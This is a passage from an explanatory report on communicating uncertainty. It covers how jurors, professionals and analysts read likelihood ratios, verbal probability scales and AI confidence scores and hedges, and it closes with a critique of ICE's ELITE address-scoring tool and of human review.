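Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across people. Baghershahi and colleagues point out that no method can promise exact coverage for each individual from a limited sample. They found that coverage correlates strongly with homophily, so the sets miss the truth more often for people who are unlike their neighbours. Their method gives more weight to held-back cases close to the new person in the network, which improved coverage for the worst-served groups. However, *HeAD-CP* (2026) reports that where neighbours tend to differ, one method that assumes homophily did up to 10.6% worse on set size than a method that ignores the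 network.

A model can also abstain by passing its least confident cases to a person. When Tae and colleagues set aside the least confident 30% of predictions, accuracy on the rest rose from 67.4% to 73.6% without any correction, and to 73.8% with HoTS. Nearly all of the gain came from abstaining rather than from better calibration.

The bank would need to choose its rule for abstaining carefully. If the model referred customers to an analyst only when its confidence was below 95%, a link alone would never lead to a referral. Linked customers are 97% likely to be honest, so the model would close their cases, even though they are 29 times as likely as the average customer to be fraudsters.

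## How readers understand statements about the strength of evidence

A well-calibrated figure is useful only if the analyst understands it. Forensic scientists have long studied this problem because jurors have to weigh DNA, fingerprints and shoe marks without training in statistics. Their findings also matter for links between people, since a likelihood ratio of 30 means the same thing for a shoe mark as for a payment.

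### Numbers, match probabilities and words

Experts have several ways to state the same evidence. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested three of them on 541 American adults, who read about a rape case in which the defendant's DNA or shoe was consistent with a trace at the scene. For moderately strong DNA evidence, the formats were:

- Numerical likelihood ratio: the results are 100 times more likely if the DNA is the defendant's than if it is a random person's.
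- Random-match probability: one person in 100 has a DNA profile consistent with the trace.
- Verbal scale: the evidence offers "moderate support" for the claim that the DNA is the defendant's.

A random-match probability is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, which is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. It is enough only if the evidence would be certain when the claim is true, as with a clean DNA profile. Links don't meet that condition, so a reader told only that 1% of honest customers have a link to a known fraudster might infer a ratio of 100. The true ratio is 30, because only 30% of fraudsters have such a link.

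An expert using a verbal scale looks up the likelihood ratio in a table and reports the matching words. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives a version based on European guidelines. The last column below applies each range to a bank customer who starts at the base rate of 0.1%.

| Likelihood ratio | Words | Resulting probability of fraud |
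|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | weak support | 0.2% to 1% |
| 10 to 100 | moderate support | 1% to 9% |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support | 9% to 50% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support | 50% to 91% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong support | 91% to 99.9% |
| over 1 million | extremely strong support | over 99.9% |

The bank's link therefore counts as "moderate support" for fraud, although the customer has only a 2.9% chance of being a fraudster. The two are consistent because "moderate support" describes only the strength of the evidence, while the 2.9% also takes the base rate into account.

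The words can even rank two customers in the wrong order. In the district with more fraud, a link has a ratio of 7, or "weak support", and 3.4% of linked customers are fraudsters. Elsewhere a link has a ratio of 18, or "moderate support", but only about 1% of linked customers are fraudsters. An analyst who investigated the "moderate" cases first would start with the customers less likely to be fraudsters.

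The boundaries between the words are also arbitrary. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* cites a scale from outside forensic science that describes ratios of 30 to 100 as "very strong evidence". An analyst who knew that scale would be puzzled to see such ratios called "moderate".

### How far readers change their minds

Researchers can measure how much weight a reader gives to evidence by asking for the odds of guilt before and after the reader sees it. Dividing the second answer by the first gives the effective likelihood ratio:

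effective likelihood ratio = reader's posterior odds / reader's prior odds

Suppose an analyst puts the odds of fraud at 1 to 1,000 before reading about a link and 1 to 200 afterwards. The effective ratio is 5. If the report gave a ratio of 30, the analyst has moved in the right direction but not far enough.

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which people received numerical likelihood ratios. Some of the papers also tested match probabilities or verbal statements. People nearly always gave the evidence too little weight. When an expert gave a ratio of 1 million, the median participant often changed their beliefs as if the ratio were less than 10. The gap between the strength of the evidence and the weight people gave it was large in all three formats.

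Part of the gap may come from how researchers asked the question. Someone who answers in whole percentages from 1 to 99 can't show an effective ratio above 9,801. Thompson and Newman gave about half of their participants a scale on which each step multiplied the odds by about ten. On average, those people moved up 2.1 steps (a factor of about 130) for evidence with a ratio of 1 million and 1.0 step (a factor of about 10) for a ratio of 100, although the first piece of evidence was 10,000 times as strong as the second. Even these answers may partly reflect the scale, since it is easier to tick a box marked "999,999 chances in 1 million" than to think of such a number.

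Readers may also have good reasons to discount a ratio. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match for one innocent person in 1,000, a reported match can't have a ratio much above 1,000, even if only one person in a million would match by coincidence. Thompson and Newman asked people how likely they thought a coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence was, and calculated how much the evidence should have changed each person's view given those answers. The weight people gave to DNA evidence was consistent with the calculation, but they gave shoeprint evidence too little weight, even though the expert had used the same figures for both.

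An analyst might similarly distrust a ratio based on payment records. Allowing for errors in the bank's records lowers the ratio for a link from 59 to 30, so discounting the figure is sensible if the bank reported 59. If it reported 30, an analyst who discounts the figure further is counting the errors twice.

Readers also have trouble telling one ratio from another. Martire, Kemp and colleagues used ratios of 4.5, 450 and 495,000 in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (2013). People responded more to 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. In another experiment in the review, people treated 5 and 55 about the same. They gave more weight to 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but treated those three about the same too. Morrison and colleagues suggest that readers may sort ratios into small and large, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450.

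The step is only a hypothesis, because most of the studies tested just two ratios, one on each side of it. At least one result doesn't fit it. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) cites an experiment in which jurors gave similar answers for fingerprint ratios from 10 to 100,000. If the step is real, analysts would give similar weight to link ratios of 12, 30 and 59, but much more to 900, the mistaken figure for links to two brothers who share a house.

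### Attempts to help readers

In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) did not find convincing evidence that an explanation helped people use likelihood ratios correctly. They showed people videos of an expert witness who gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000, and for some of them the expert also explained how to use it. Among people who heard the explanation, 7 out of 232 (3.0%) updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 out of 272 (0.74%) among those who didn't. These figures exclude apparently correct answers from people who started at even odds, because a common mistake would have given the same answer.

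A better explanation might help viewers more. The expert illustrated the calculation with a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of the ratio in the case. The first example also started from even odds, where the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so some viewers may have concluded that the two are always equal.

Charts that convert a starting probability into a final one haven't helped much either. In one study with a ratio of 25, the median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9.0 without a chart and between 4.1 and 5.4 with one.

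Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research doesn't show which format is best. They recommend that future studies concentrate on numerical ratios, because the words have no fixed meaning without the table that defines them. Experts still dispute whether to report such ratios at all. Format may matter less in a longer document. According to *Current state*, a 2026 review of DNA evidence, Bali and Martire found no significant effect of format when people read an entire expert report instead of a short extract.

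Another option is to give error rates. In an experiment with 738 people, *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* found that readers distinguished strong from weak evidence better when given information about performance and errors than when given a likelihood ratio. Morrison and colleagues object that error rates and likelihood ratios aren't comparable when the evidence is a continuous measurement. But a link is either on record or not, so the bank could report that 30% of fraudsters and 1% of honest customers have one, though the analyst would still need the base rate of fraud.

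### When weak evidence backfires

Readers sometimes treat weak evidence against a person as evidence in the person's favor. In the first experiment by Martire and colleagues, 494 people read a summary of a theft trial in which an expert gave weak, moderate or strong shoe-mark evidence against the defendant and described its strength in numbers or in words. Perkins reports in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* that people thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty after reading that the evidence was 4.5 times more likely if his shoe had made the mark. When the expert instead used the equivalent words, "weak or limited" support, they thought him less likely to be guilty than before.

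Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. In a second experiment, with 411 people, the expert's evidence sometimes favoured the defendant. Weak evidence of innocence did not backfire in the same way.

Martire's group tested in another experiment in 2014 whether the format made a difference. Weak evidence backfired for 64% of people who read only the words, but for 32% of those who also saw the whole verbal scale. It backfired for 38% of those who saw a mark on a line running from one hypothesis to the other, and for 13% of those who saw a number. Some of the remaining cases may be people who weren't paying attention, a risk that Morrison and colleagues note in online experiments.

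One explanation is that readers expect a prosecutor to present the best evidence available, so they take weak evidence as a sign that there is nothing better. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested this with a game in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. A contestant who wants the judge to say "longer" sees all five and chooses one to show. Suppose that stick is 6 inches long.

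By itself, a 6-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer". If the contestant picked it at random and all lengths were equally likely, the other four sticks would average 5 inches and the whole set 5.2. But if the contestant has shown the longest stick, the other four are all between 1 and 6 inches. They would average 3.5 inches and the whole set 4.0, so the judge should lean towards "shorter".

The 723 participants mostly behaved this way. Sixty-seven percent of them expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence. After seeing weak evidence, this group leaned against the conclusion it supported, with an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others averaged 50.1, so the evidence barely moved them. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) argues mathematically that when people report results selectively, weak evidence can make even a perfectly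 rational reader less confident.

An analyst could reason similarly about a fraud report. The system at OCBC passes on the ten measures that moved a customer's score most, so if the first is a weak link, the analyst can correctly infer that the others are weaker still. But the score may already reflect the lack of other evidence, so the analyst shouldn't lower it again.

Berger and Stoel (2018), in *Response to "a study of the perception of verbal expressions"*, propose instead that readers confuse the strength of the evidence with the probability of guilt. Someone who reads "weak support for guilt" may take it to mean that guilt is improbable, conclude that innocence is probable, and then treat the statement as strong evidence of innocence. At the bank, such a reader would correctly conclude that fraud is improbable, since it is improbable even for a linked customer, but would be mistaken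 in thinking that the link had made it less probable.

This would help explain why words backfire more often than numbers, because "weak" sounds like a low probability and "4.5 times more likely" doesn't. The game better explains why only some people show the effect. Both explanations could be right, and Barnett and colleagues accept that other causes may contribute.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

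Evidence can also seem far too strong when readers confuse its strength with the probability of guilt. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the likelihood ratio as if it were the posterior odds, which ignores the prior odds. The bank's report might correctly state that a link is 30 times more probable if the customer is a fraudster than if not. An analyst who commits the fallacy reads this as "the customer is 30 times more likely to be a fraudster than not", which is a probability of 97% instead of 2.9%. To justify that probability, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 30,000.

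People also commit the fallacy with match probabilities. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* describes a 1987 experiment in which people learned that an innocent man's hair had a 2% chance of being indistinguishable from the criminal's. Some concluded that the suspect was 98% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Newman illustrate the problem with the example of a DNA profile that one person in a million shares. More than 300 people in the United States would match it, and the DNA alone can't show which of them left the trace.

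Someone who commits the fallacy in effect assumes that guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start. This does little harm when other evidence has already brought the odds close to even, but it does great harm in a search through a million customers.

Estimates of how common the fallacy is depend on how researchers test for it. When they ask people for odds or probabilities before and after the evidence, few give answers that match the fallacy. In one study the rate was 2% for people who read a match probability and 8% for those who read a likelihood ratio. In the study by Thompson, Grady and Morrison it was 13% with the explanation and 17% without it.

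The rates are much higher when researchers show people a statement containing the fallacy and ask whether it is correct. When Thompson and Newman showed people two such statements, at least one seemed correct to 86% of those who had read likelihood ratios, 78% of those who had read match probabilities and 26% of those who had read only words. But in a similar test by other researchers, 84% of people who had read words failed to spot the fallacy, so words may not be safer. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people agreed with statements because they resembled what they had read earlier.

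Even the lower rates would matter at a bank. If 15 analysts in 100 committed the fallacy and the rest gave the link too little weight, the median analyst would seem too cautious, but 15 would be almost certain that an ordinary customer with the link was a criminal.

The opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss evidence because it also fits many other people. An analyst might argue that a link to a known fraudster means nothing because 9,990 honest customers also have one, even though the link makes fraud 29 times as probable as before.

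### "Likely", "unlikely" and "possible"

A report could avoid likelihood ratios and describe the final probability in words, as intelligence agencies and climate scientists often do. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how well this works on 924 people, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse, and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

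The researchers compared these ranges with the official American scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. They measured the overlap between the two ranges as a share of their total span. If someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1% to 15%, the ranges would share 10 points out of a span of 19, or 53%.

With words alone, the average overlap was 32%. Printing the official range in brackets after the word raised it to 66%. Putting the ranges in a separate table gave 39%, and showing them when the reader hovered over the word gave 40%. The last two methods did little because readers rarely used them. Only 47% of those with a link to the table clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two sentences out of eight.

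Even when shown the numbers, readers did not fully accept the official ranges. Their estimates also varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for the positive terms, which is a concern for fraud, where nearly every probability is low. On the American scale, a linked customer's 2.9% probability of fraud would fall in the lowest category, "almost no chance". A bank could therefore truthfully report both "moderate support" for fraud by the customer and "almost no chance" of it.

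Earlier studies of climate reports found the same pattern, but readers did worse overall. Wintle and colleagues cite one in which people's best estimates fell within the official range for 21% of statements when they had no table, 19% when they had one and 30% when the text included the numbers. This is partly because the categories on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, including probabilities that are also "very likely". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that some readers reversed the order of the terms.

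Organisations don't agree on what words such as "likely" mean either. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60% to 90% for NATO and 66% to 90% for EFSA. A 58% chance would be "likely" to an American intelligence agency but not to NATO or EFSA. Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person tends to use such words consistently but that people differ a lot from each other, so two colleagues could misunderstand each other without noticing.

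Professionals can disagree just as much. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. For one of them, "triggering is likely" meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Forecast users' estimates for the same word ranged from below 10% to 100%. Some forecasters may consider even 10% a high probability for an avalanche. A fraud analyst used to a base rate of 0.1% might similarly call a 2.9% chance "likely".

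"Possible" is worse, because it sets hardly any limit on the probability. Fraud is possible for every one of the bank's customers, for example. The American scale doesn't include "possible" among its seven terms.

Readers seem to understand probabilities better when they are given as numbers, with or without words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's scale, in which readers came closer to the intended meaning with numerical ranges, alone or beside the words, than with words alone. Some organisations avoid numbers because they fear suggesting false precision. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers anyway over eight years, writing for instance "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first but got used to it.

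These experiments measured whether readers understood what the writer meant, not whether they made good decisions. A reader who correctly understands "2% to 4%" could still freeze the account.

### From mock jurors to analysts

Most participants in the forensic experiments were students, online volunteers or potential jurors. Bank analysts and police officers read such reports every week and might understand them better.

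Professional experience alone doesn't seem to be enough for people to understand forensic reports correctly. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by professionals and students* (2023), van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues gave fingerprint reports to 96 students and to 269 detectives, crime scene investigators, prosecutors, lawyers and judges. The professionals did no better than the students overall. They answered about a quarter of the questions incorrectly and overestimated how well they understood the reports, according to an earlier paper on the same group, *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals* (2020).

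The professionals also tended to overestimate the strength of the evidence, whereas mock jurors usually give it too little weight. The two findings are hard to compare because the professionals answered questions about what a report meant, while the mock jurors gave odds or probabilities. But a bank can't assume its analysts will underweight evidence just because mock jurors do.

Training may help with some mistakes. In one study in Morrison and colleagues' review, 69% of forensic-medicine students accepted statements containing the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 15% of criminal-justice professionals. Van Straalen and colleagues think a large part of the problem is that professionals rarely get feedback on whether they have understood a report correctly. A bank could provide some of this feedback by testing analysts on old cases whose answers it knows.

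Other features of the experiments also make their exact figures a poor guide to how analysts would respond. In seven of the 17 papers, participants judged the defendant's guilt, although the expert's ratio concerned only who had left a trace. A juror who accepted the ratio completely could still doubt that the person who left the shoe mark was the thief. The same problem can arise at a bank if the report gives a ratio for "these two customers know each other" and the analyst has to decide about fraud. Participants in all 17 papers also responded individually, while juries discuss the evidence together, and an analyst may have to ask a supervisor before freezing an account.

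## What people do with confidence scores and hedged wording from AI

An AI system can report its uncertainty as a confidence score, such as "80%", or in words, such as "I'm not sure, but...". Researchers have tested how both affect people's decisions, though mostly in tasks involving puzzles, photographs and house prices rather than accusations.

### Scores that match accuracy and scores that don't

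In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles, along with advice and confidence scores from an AI system. Calibrated scores improved accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated scores improved it by only 2%. People tended to accept wrong answers that came with a high score and to reject correct answers that came with a low, miscalibrated score. They also rated the system as more useful when its confidence was high, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to display high scores.

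People rarely notice when an AI's confidence scores are miscalibrated. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average score was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the scores were too low, about right or too high, then gave them the same task.

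| AI's average score | Noticed the fault, not told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Noticed the fault, told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (right) | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

Telling people that the AI's confidence scores were faulty didn't significantly improve their results. Those with the overconfident AI followed its wrong answers less often (32%, down from 41%) but rejected its correct answers more often (80%, up from 73%). They distrusted the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. About a quarter of people still misjudged the scores after reading the warning and ticking a box to confirm that they understood it.

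The wording of the warning may have been part of the problem. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Anyone who took the example literally would have corrected too much. The participants also got feedback on ten practice photographs, but it takes about 140 answers to distinguish an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. An analyst who learns how a few cases a month turned out would have the same difficulty.

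Li and colleagues conclude that the real solution is to calibrate the scores, and that until then people should at least know when scores are unreliable. A bank that knows its scores are too high can usually do better than warn people, because it can correct the scores before displaying them.

### Randomness and gaps in knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is unpredictable or because the model has seen too few similar cases. The bank has both problems. Its figure of 2.9% for linked customers comes from more than 10,000 people, and counting more of them would barely reduce the uncertainty about any one customer. Its likelihood ratio of 18 for linked customers outside the higher-fraud district comes from only 20 fraudsters, and more cases would make it more precise.

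Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Participants estimated the price of a house, saw a price range from an AI, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance as

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

where the AI's estimate is the middle of its range. Someone who starts at $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and moves to $350,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

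In the first experiment, 80 people learned that the width of the range came either from randomness in prices or from gaps in the AI's knowledge. They relied less on wider ranges, but the source of the uncertainty made no significant difference. In the second, another 80 people saw either the range alone or the range with a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". People gave the advice an average weight of 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them, which was not a significant difference. Those who saw the ratings did respond to them. The average weight was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high, with at least half of the answers in the very high case ignoring the advice completely.

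*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) found that, among 240 people predicting health insurance costs, both kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance on the AI, but randomness in the data reduced it more than gaps in the model's knowledge did. In the first house-price experiment, reliance instead fell slightly faster when people thought the AI lacked knowledge. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The tasks also differed, and people may find randomness in medical costs more worrying than in house prices.

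Neither result shows whether people respond sensibly to the two kinds of uncertainty. An analyst who learns that a figure is based on 20 cases could reasonably rely on it as much as on any other figure but ask for more information before acting. Weight of advice doesn't measure whether people ask for more information.

When the AI gave a price range, people changed their estimates much less if their first estimate fell inside it. Holstein and colleagues point out that wider ranges are more likely to contain that estimate, so a very uncertain AI can seem to confirm what someone already believed. If the bank investigated only its strangest cases, it could honestly report that between 1.5% and 92% of linked customers are fraudsters. An analyst who suspected a 5% chance of fraud and one who suspected 80% would both find their estimates inside that range.

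More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high amounts of information about its uncertainty. Both the moderate and high amounts helped people understand the system and reduced the mental effort it required, but the high amount didn't make the system seem more transparent. The researchers favour a moderate amount.

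### "I'm not sure, but..."

Language models can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. The researchers chose four questions that the AI got right and four that it got wrong. For some participants, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...".

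| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges improved people's accuracy by about nine points. The impersonal ones had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But people did best without the AI, partly because 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw unhedged answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI.

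The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other, and the hedges couldn't have helped people know which answers to doubt. They seem to have made people more careful in general. Even on answers without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 74% of the time, compared with 64% for people who never saw a hedge.

General caution helps only if the AI is often wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when the AI was right. At those rates, adding hedges at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The estimates are too uncertain to rely on that exact figure, but a company shouldn't assume that a hedge that helped when an AI was right half the time would also help with a much more accurate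 AI.

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from differences in how accurate the AI was, how informative its scores or hedges were, and what the researchers measured. In the medical questions, relying less on the AI was an improvement because the AI was no better than chance. In the city photographs, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone about 65%, so relying less on it often meant rejecting good advice. The puzzle experiment's scores were informative when calibrated, while the medical hedges never were. The house-price experiments measured how far people changed their estimates, not whether the estimates became more accurate.

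All these tasks also differ from fraud detection in their base rates. A person who ignores the AI and guesses on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers will be right about half the time, while a fraud analyst who guesses "fraudster" for linked customers will be right only 3% of the time.

### How far to trust a language model's stated confidence

Outside these experiments, the model itself produces the hedges and scores, and they often don't match its accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models regularly used phrases such as "obviously" and "I'm not sure", but with poor calibration. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked leading models thousands of expert-level questions and had them state their confidence from 0% to 100%. Most answered fewer than one in ten correctly, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points.

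That test was unusually harsh. Its designers kept only questions that leading models had failed, so a model that was well calibrated on ordinary questions would still have looked overconfident. Those models are also old now. The Gemma-4 example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) is more encouraging, because the model calculated its probabilities exactly when it reasoned first. But the prompt contained all the information needed for the calculation. A model that reads a customer's file usually has no reliable figure for how often honest customers have similar links, so careful reasoning alone can't produce a calibrated probability.

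Readers can also misjudge an AI's confidence because of its writing style. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers from the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. A fluent page of explanation about a customer's contacts could therefore make a weak link more convincing than a single line would.

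Like the word "possible", a verbal hedge can cover very different probabilities. "I'm not certain, but this customer may be involved in fraud" is true of both a customer with one link (2.9%) and one with two independent links (47%), though the bank might reasonably investigate only the second.

### What "linked to" suggests

Many reports contain no hedge, only a phrase such as "linked to a known fraudster". The phrase can be true and still mislead, because it doesn't distinguish a brother from a landlord, or a shared business from one payment for a bicycle. "Known associate" is worse. "Known" suggests that somebody has checked the relationship, and police often use the phrase for accomplices.

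People draw conclusions from hedged wording even when it contains no accusation. In *Incrimination through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people newspaper-style headlines about strangers. Some headlines were assertions that a person was linked with something disreputable, such as the Mafia, while others were only questions about whether the person was. The questions damaged people's impressions of the person almost as much as the assertions did. Even a denial of the link left a worse impression than a neutral headline about the person arriving in a city.

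In a further experiment, attributing a headline to an untrustworthy newspaper weakened the effect of an assertion more than that of a question. This suggests that readers are less sceptical of hints than of claims. The effect may be smaller in a bank, where an analyst has more information than a headline. Still, writing "no confirmed link to organised crime" in an honest customer's file is risky, because it introduces a suspicion the reader may not have had.

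In an Oregon immigration case, officers used the vague phrase "immigration nexus" for people who appeared on a map of potential targets. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports testimony that the phrase could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities. It could apply to someone who had immigrated lawfully and become an American citizen.

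### An address score on officers' phones

ELITE, a tool Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), displays potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. Some addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app comes as standard on deportation officers' phones (*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, 2026).

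The score concerns a link between a person and a place. What it measures is less clear. 404 Media describes it as confidence in the address, while Loftus describes it as confidence in the accuracy of the information about a target. A score of 60 could mean at least three things:

- Of the people with this score, 60% live at the address.
- The databases that ICE searches agree fairly well about the address.
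- The software is fairly confident that it copied the address correctly from a document.

These can differ widely for the same person, since software can perfectly copy an outdated address that every database shares.

The government's account fits the third meaning best. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE), an entry in DHS's 2025 list of its AI systems, describes software that uses commercial language models to extract addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. The entry doesn't mention a map or a confidence score, and it gives no accuracy figure. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that the public record also lacks details of ELITE's precise data sources, officers' training and the safeguards for human review. Just Futures Law has sued for documents about ICE's work with Palantir, including training material,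 according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

At least one officer treated the score as a probability. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes testimony from 404 Media in which the officer said that if one pin on the map marked a house and the likelihood of the person living there was "like 10 percent", the team would go to a denser area instead.

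That makes sense for a team that wants to find somebody, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence about any one resident. Suppose a block of flats has 20 pins, each with a 10% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 people lives there. Each person still has only a 10% chance of living there, and someone officers meet in the car park may not be one of the 20. If all the addresses came from the same outdated list, the 88% would be too high.

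### From an address to an arrest in Woodburn

The Oregon case concerns arrests in towns such as Woodburn in late 2025. An officer had called one apartment complex there "target rich", which according to testimony meant that the owners of several vehicles had a criminal or immigration nexus. Biometric Update reports that officers saw a man get into a white van, looked up its number plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving.

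Later an officer photographed a woman and ran her picture through Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app. The app returned someone who looked similar, but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and a second search returned a different person. Officers arrested her without a warrant.

Each step in linking a van to a target adds uncertainty. Suppose a vehicle register names the current owner correctly 90% of the time, the owner is the person on the target list 90% of the time, and owners drive their own vans 70% of the time. The chance that the driver is the target is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 57%. An officer who hears "the van belongs to a target" could easily assume the chance is much higher.

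In a February 2026 opinion, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai highlighted testimony that, "generally speaking", ELITE's leads were "not accurate". This was one witness's impression, not a measured error rate, and the court did not rule on the software itself. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the judge temporarily barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first assessed whether that particular person was likely to escape before a warrant could be obtained. The government appealed in April 2026. Its lawyers had argued that ICE had already told officers in a January memo to make and record that assessment.

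### Driving patterns near the border

In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol uses cameras to read number plates and an algorithm to flag vehicles whose origin, destination and route seem suspicious. Agents may then ask local police to stop the driver, and the police may mention only a minor offence such as speeding. US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the Associated Press that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict policies and constitutional limits.

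Smugglers are rare on most roads, so, as with the bank's links, most drivers flagged for taking a route that smugglers strongly favour might still be innocent. Judging the programme requires knowing what share of the drivers it flags turn out to be smuggling. The number of seizures isn't enough, because it leaves out the innocent drivers whom police stopped.

A stop for speeding can also conceal the inference. The driver can't explain an unusual route if nobody mentions it, and the officer may know only that federal agents are interested in the car.

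### Whether human review makes a tool low-risk

DHS doesn't class ELITE as a "high-impact" system, a rating that would bring stricter safeguards. The rating applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that 35 of the department's law enforcement systems have it. DHS reasons that ELITE produces only tidied-up address data, that officers review and validate the data, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

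This argument would be fairly good if ELITE only copied addresses, because an officer could compare the address with the one in the warrant and correct any mistake. But officers have also used ELITE to decide where to look for people, and no single document shows whether that was a good choice. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at the White House budget office, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see". Just Security had already objected to similar reasoning about other DHS tools, because people tend to defer to automated results and a result may feed into an investigation or prosecution even if someone reviews it.

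The experiments support part of that objection. Most people in the city photograph task didn't notice that the AI was overconfident, and people who saw wrong medical answers did much worse than people who had no AI. But review can still help. People with calibrated scores improved on their first answers by about 12 points. If they began near the usual 65%, they ended at about 77%, which is better than the AI's 70%.

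Those people had information of their own, since they could look at the photograph. A reviewer who sees only the system's output can do little more than approve it, and consulting a second database doesn't help if it copied the address from the first.

Reviewers also need time. If a bank analyst spent half an hour on each of the 10,290 linked customers, the work would take about 5,100 hours, which is a year's work for three full-time analysts. An analyst who reviewed 50 of these customers would have a 23% chance of finding no fraudsters. In Oregon, an ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would give agents little reason to spend long on doubtful leads.

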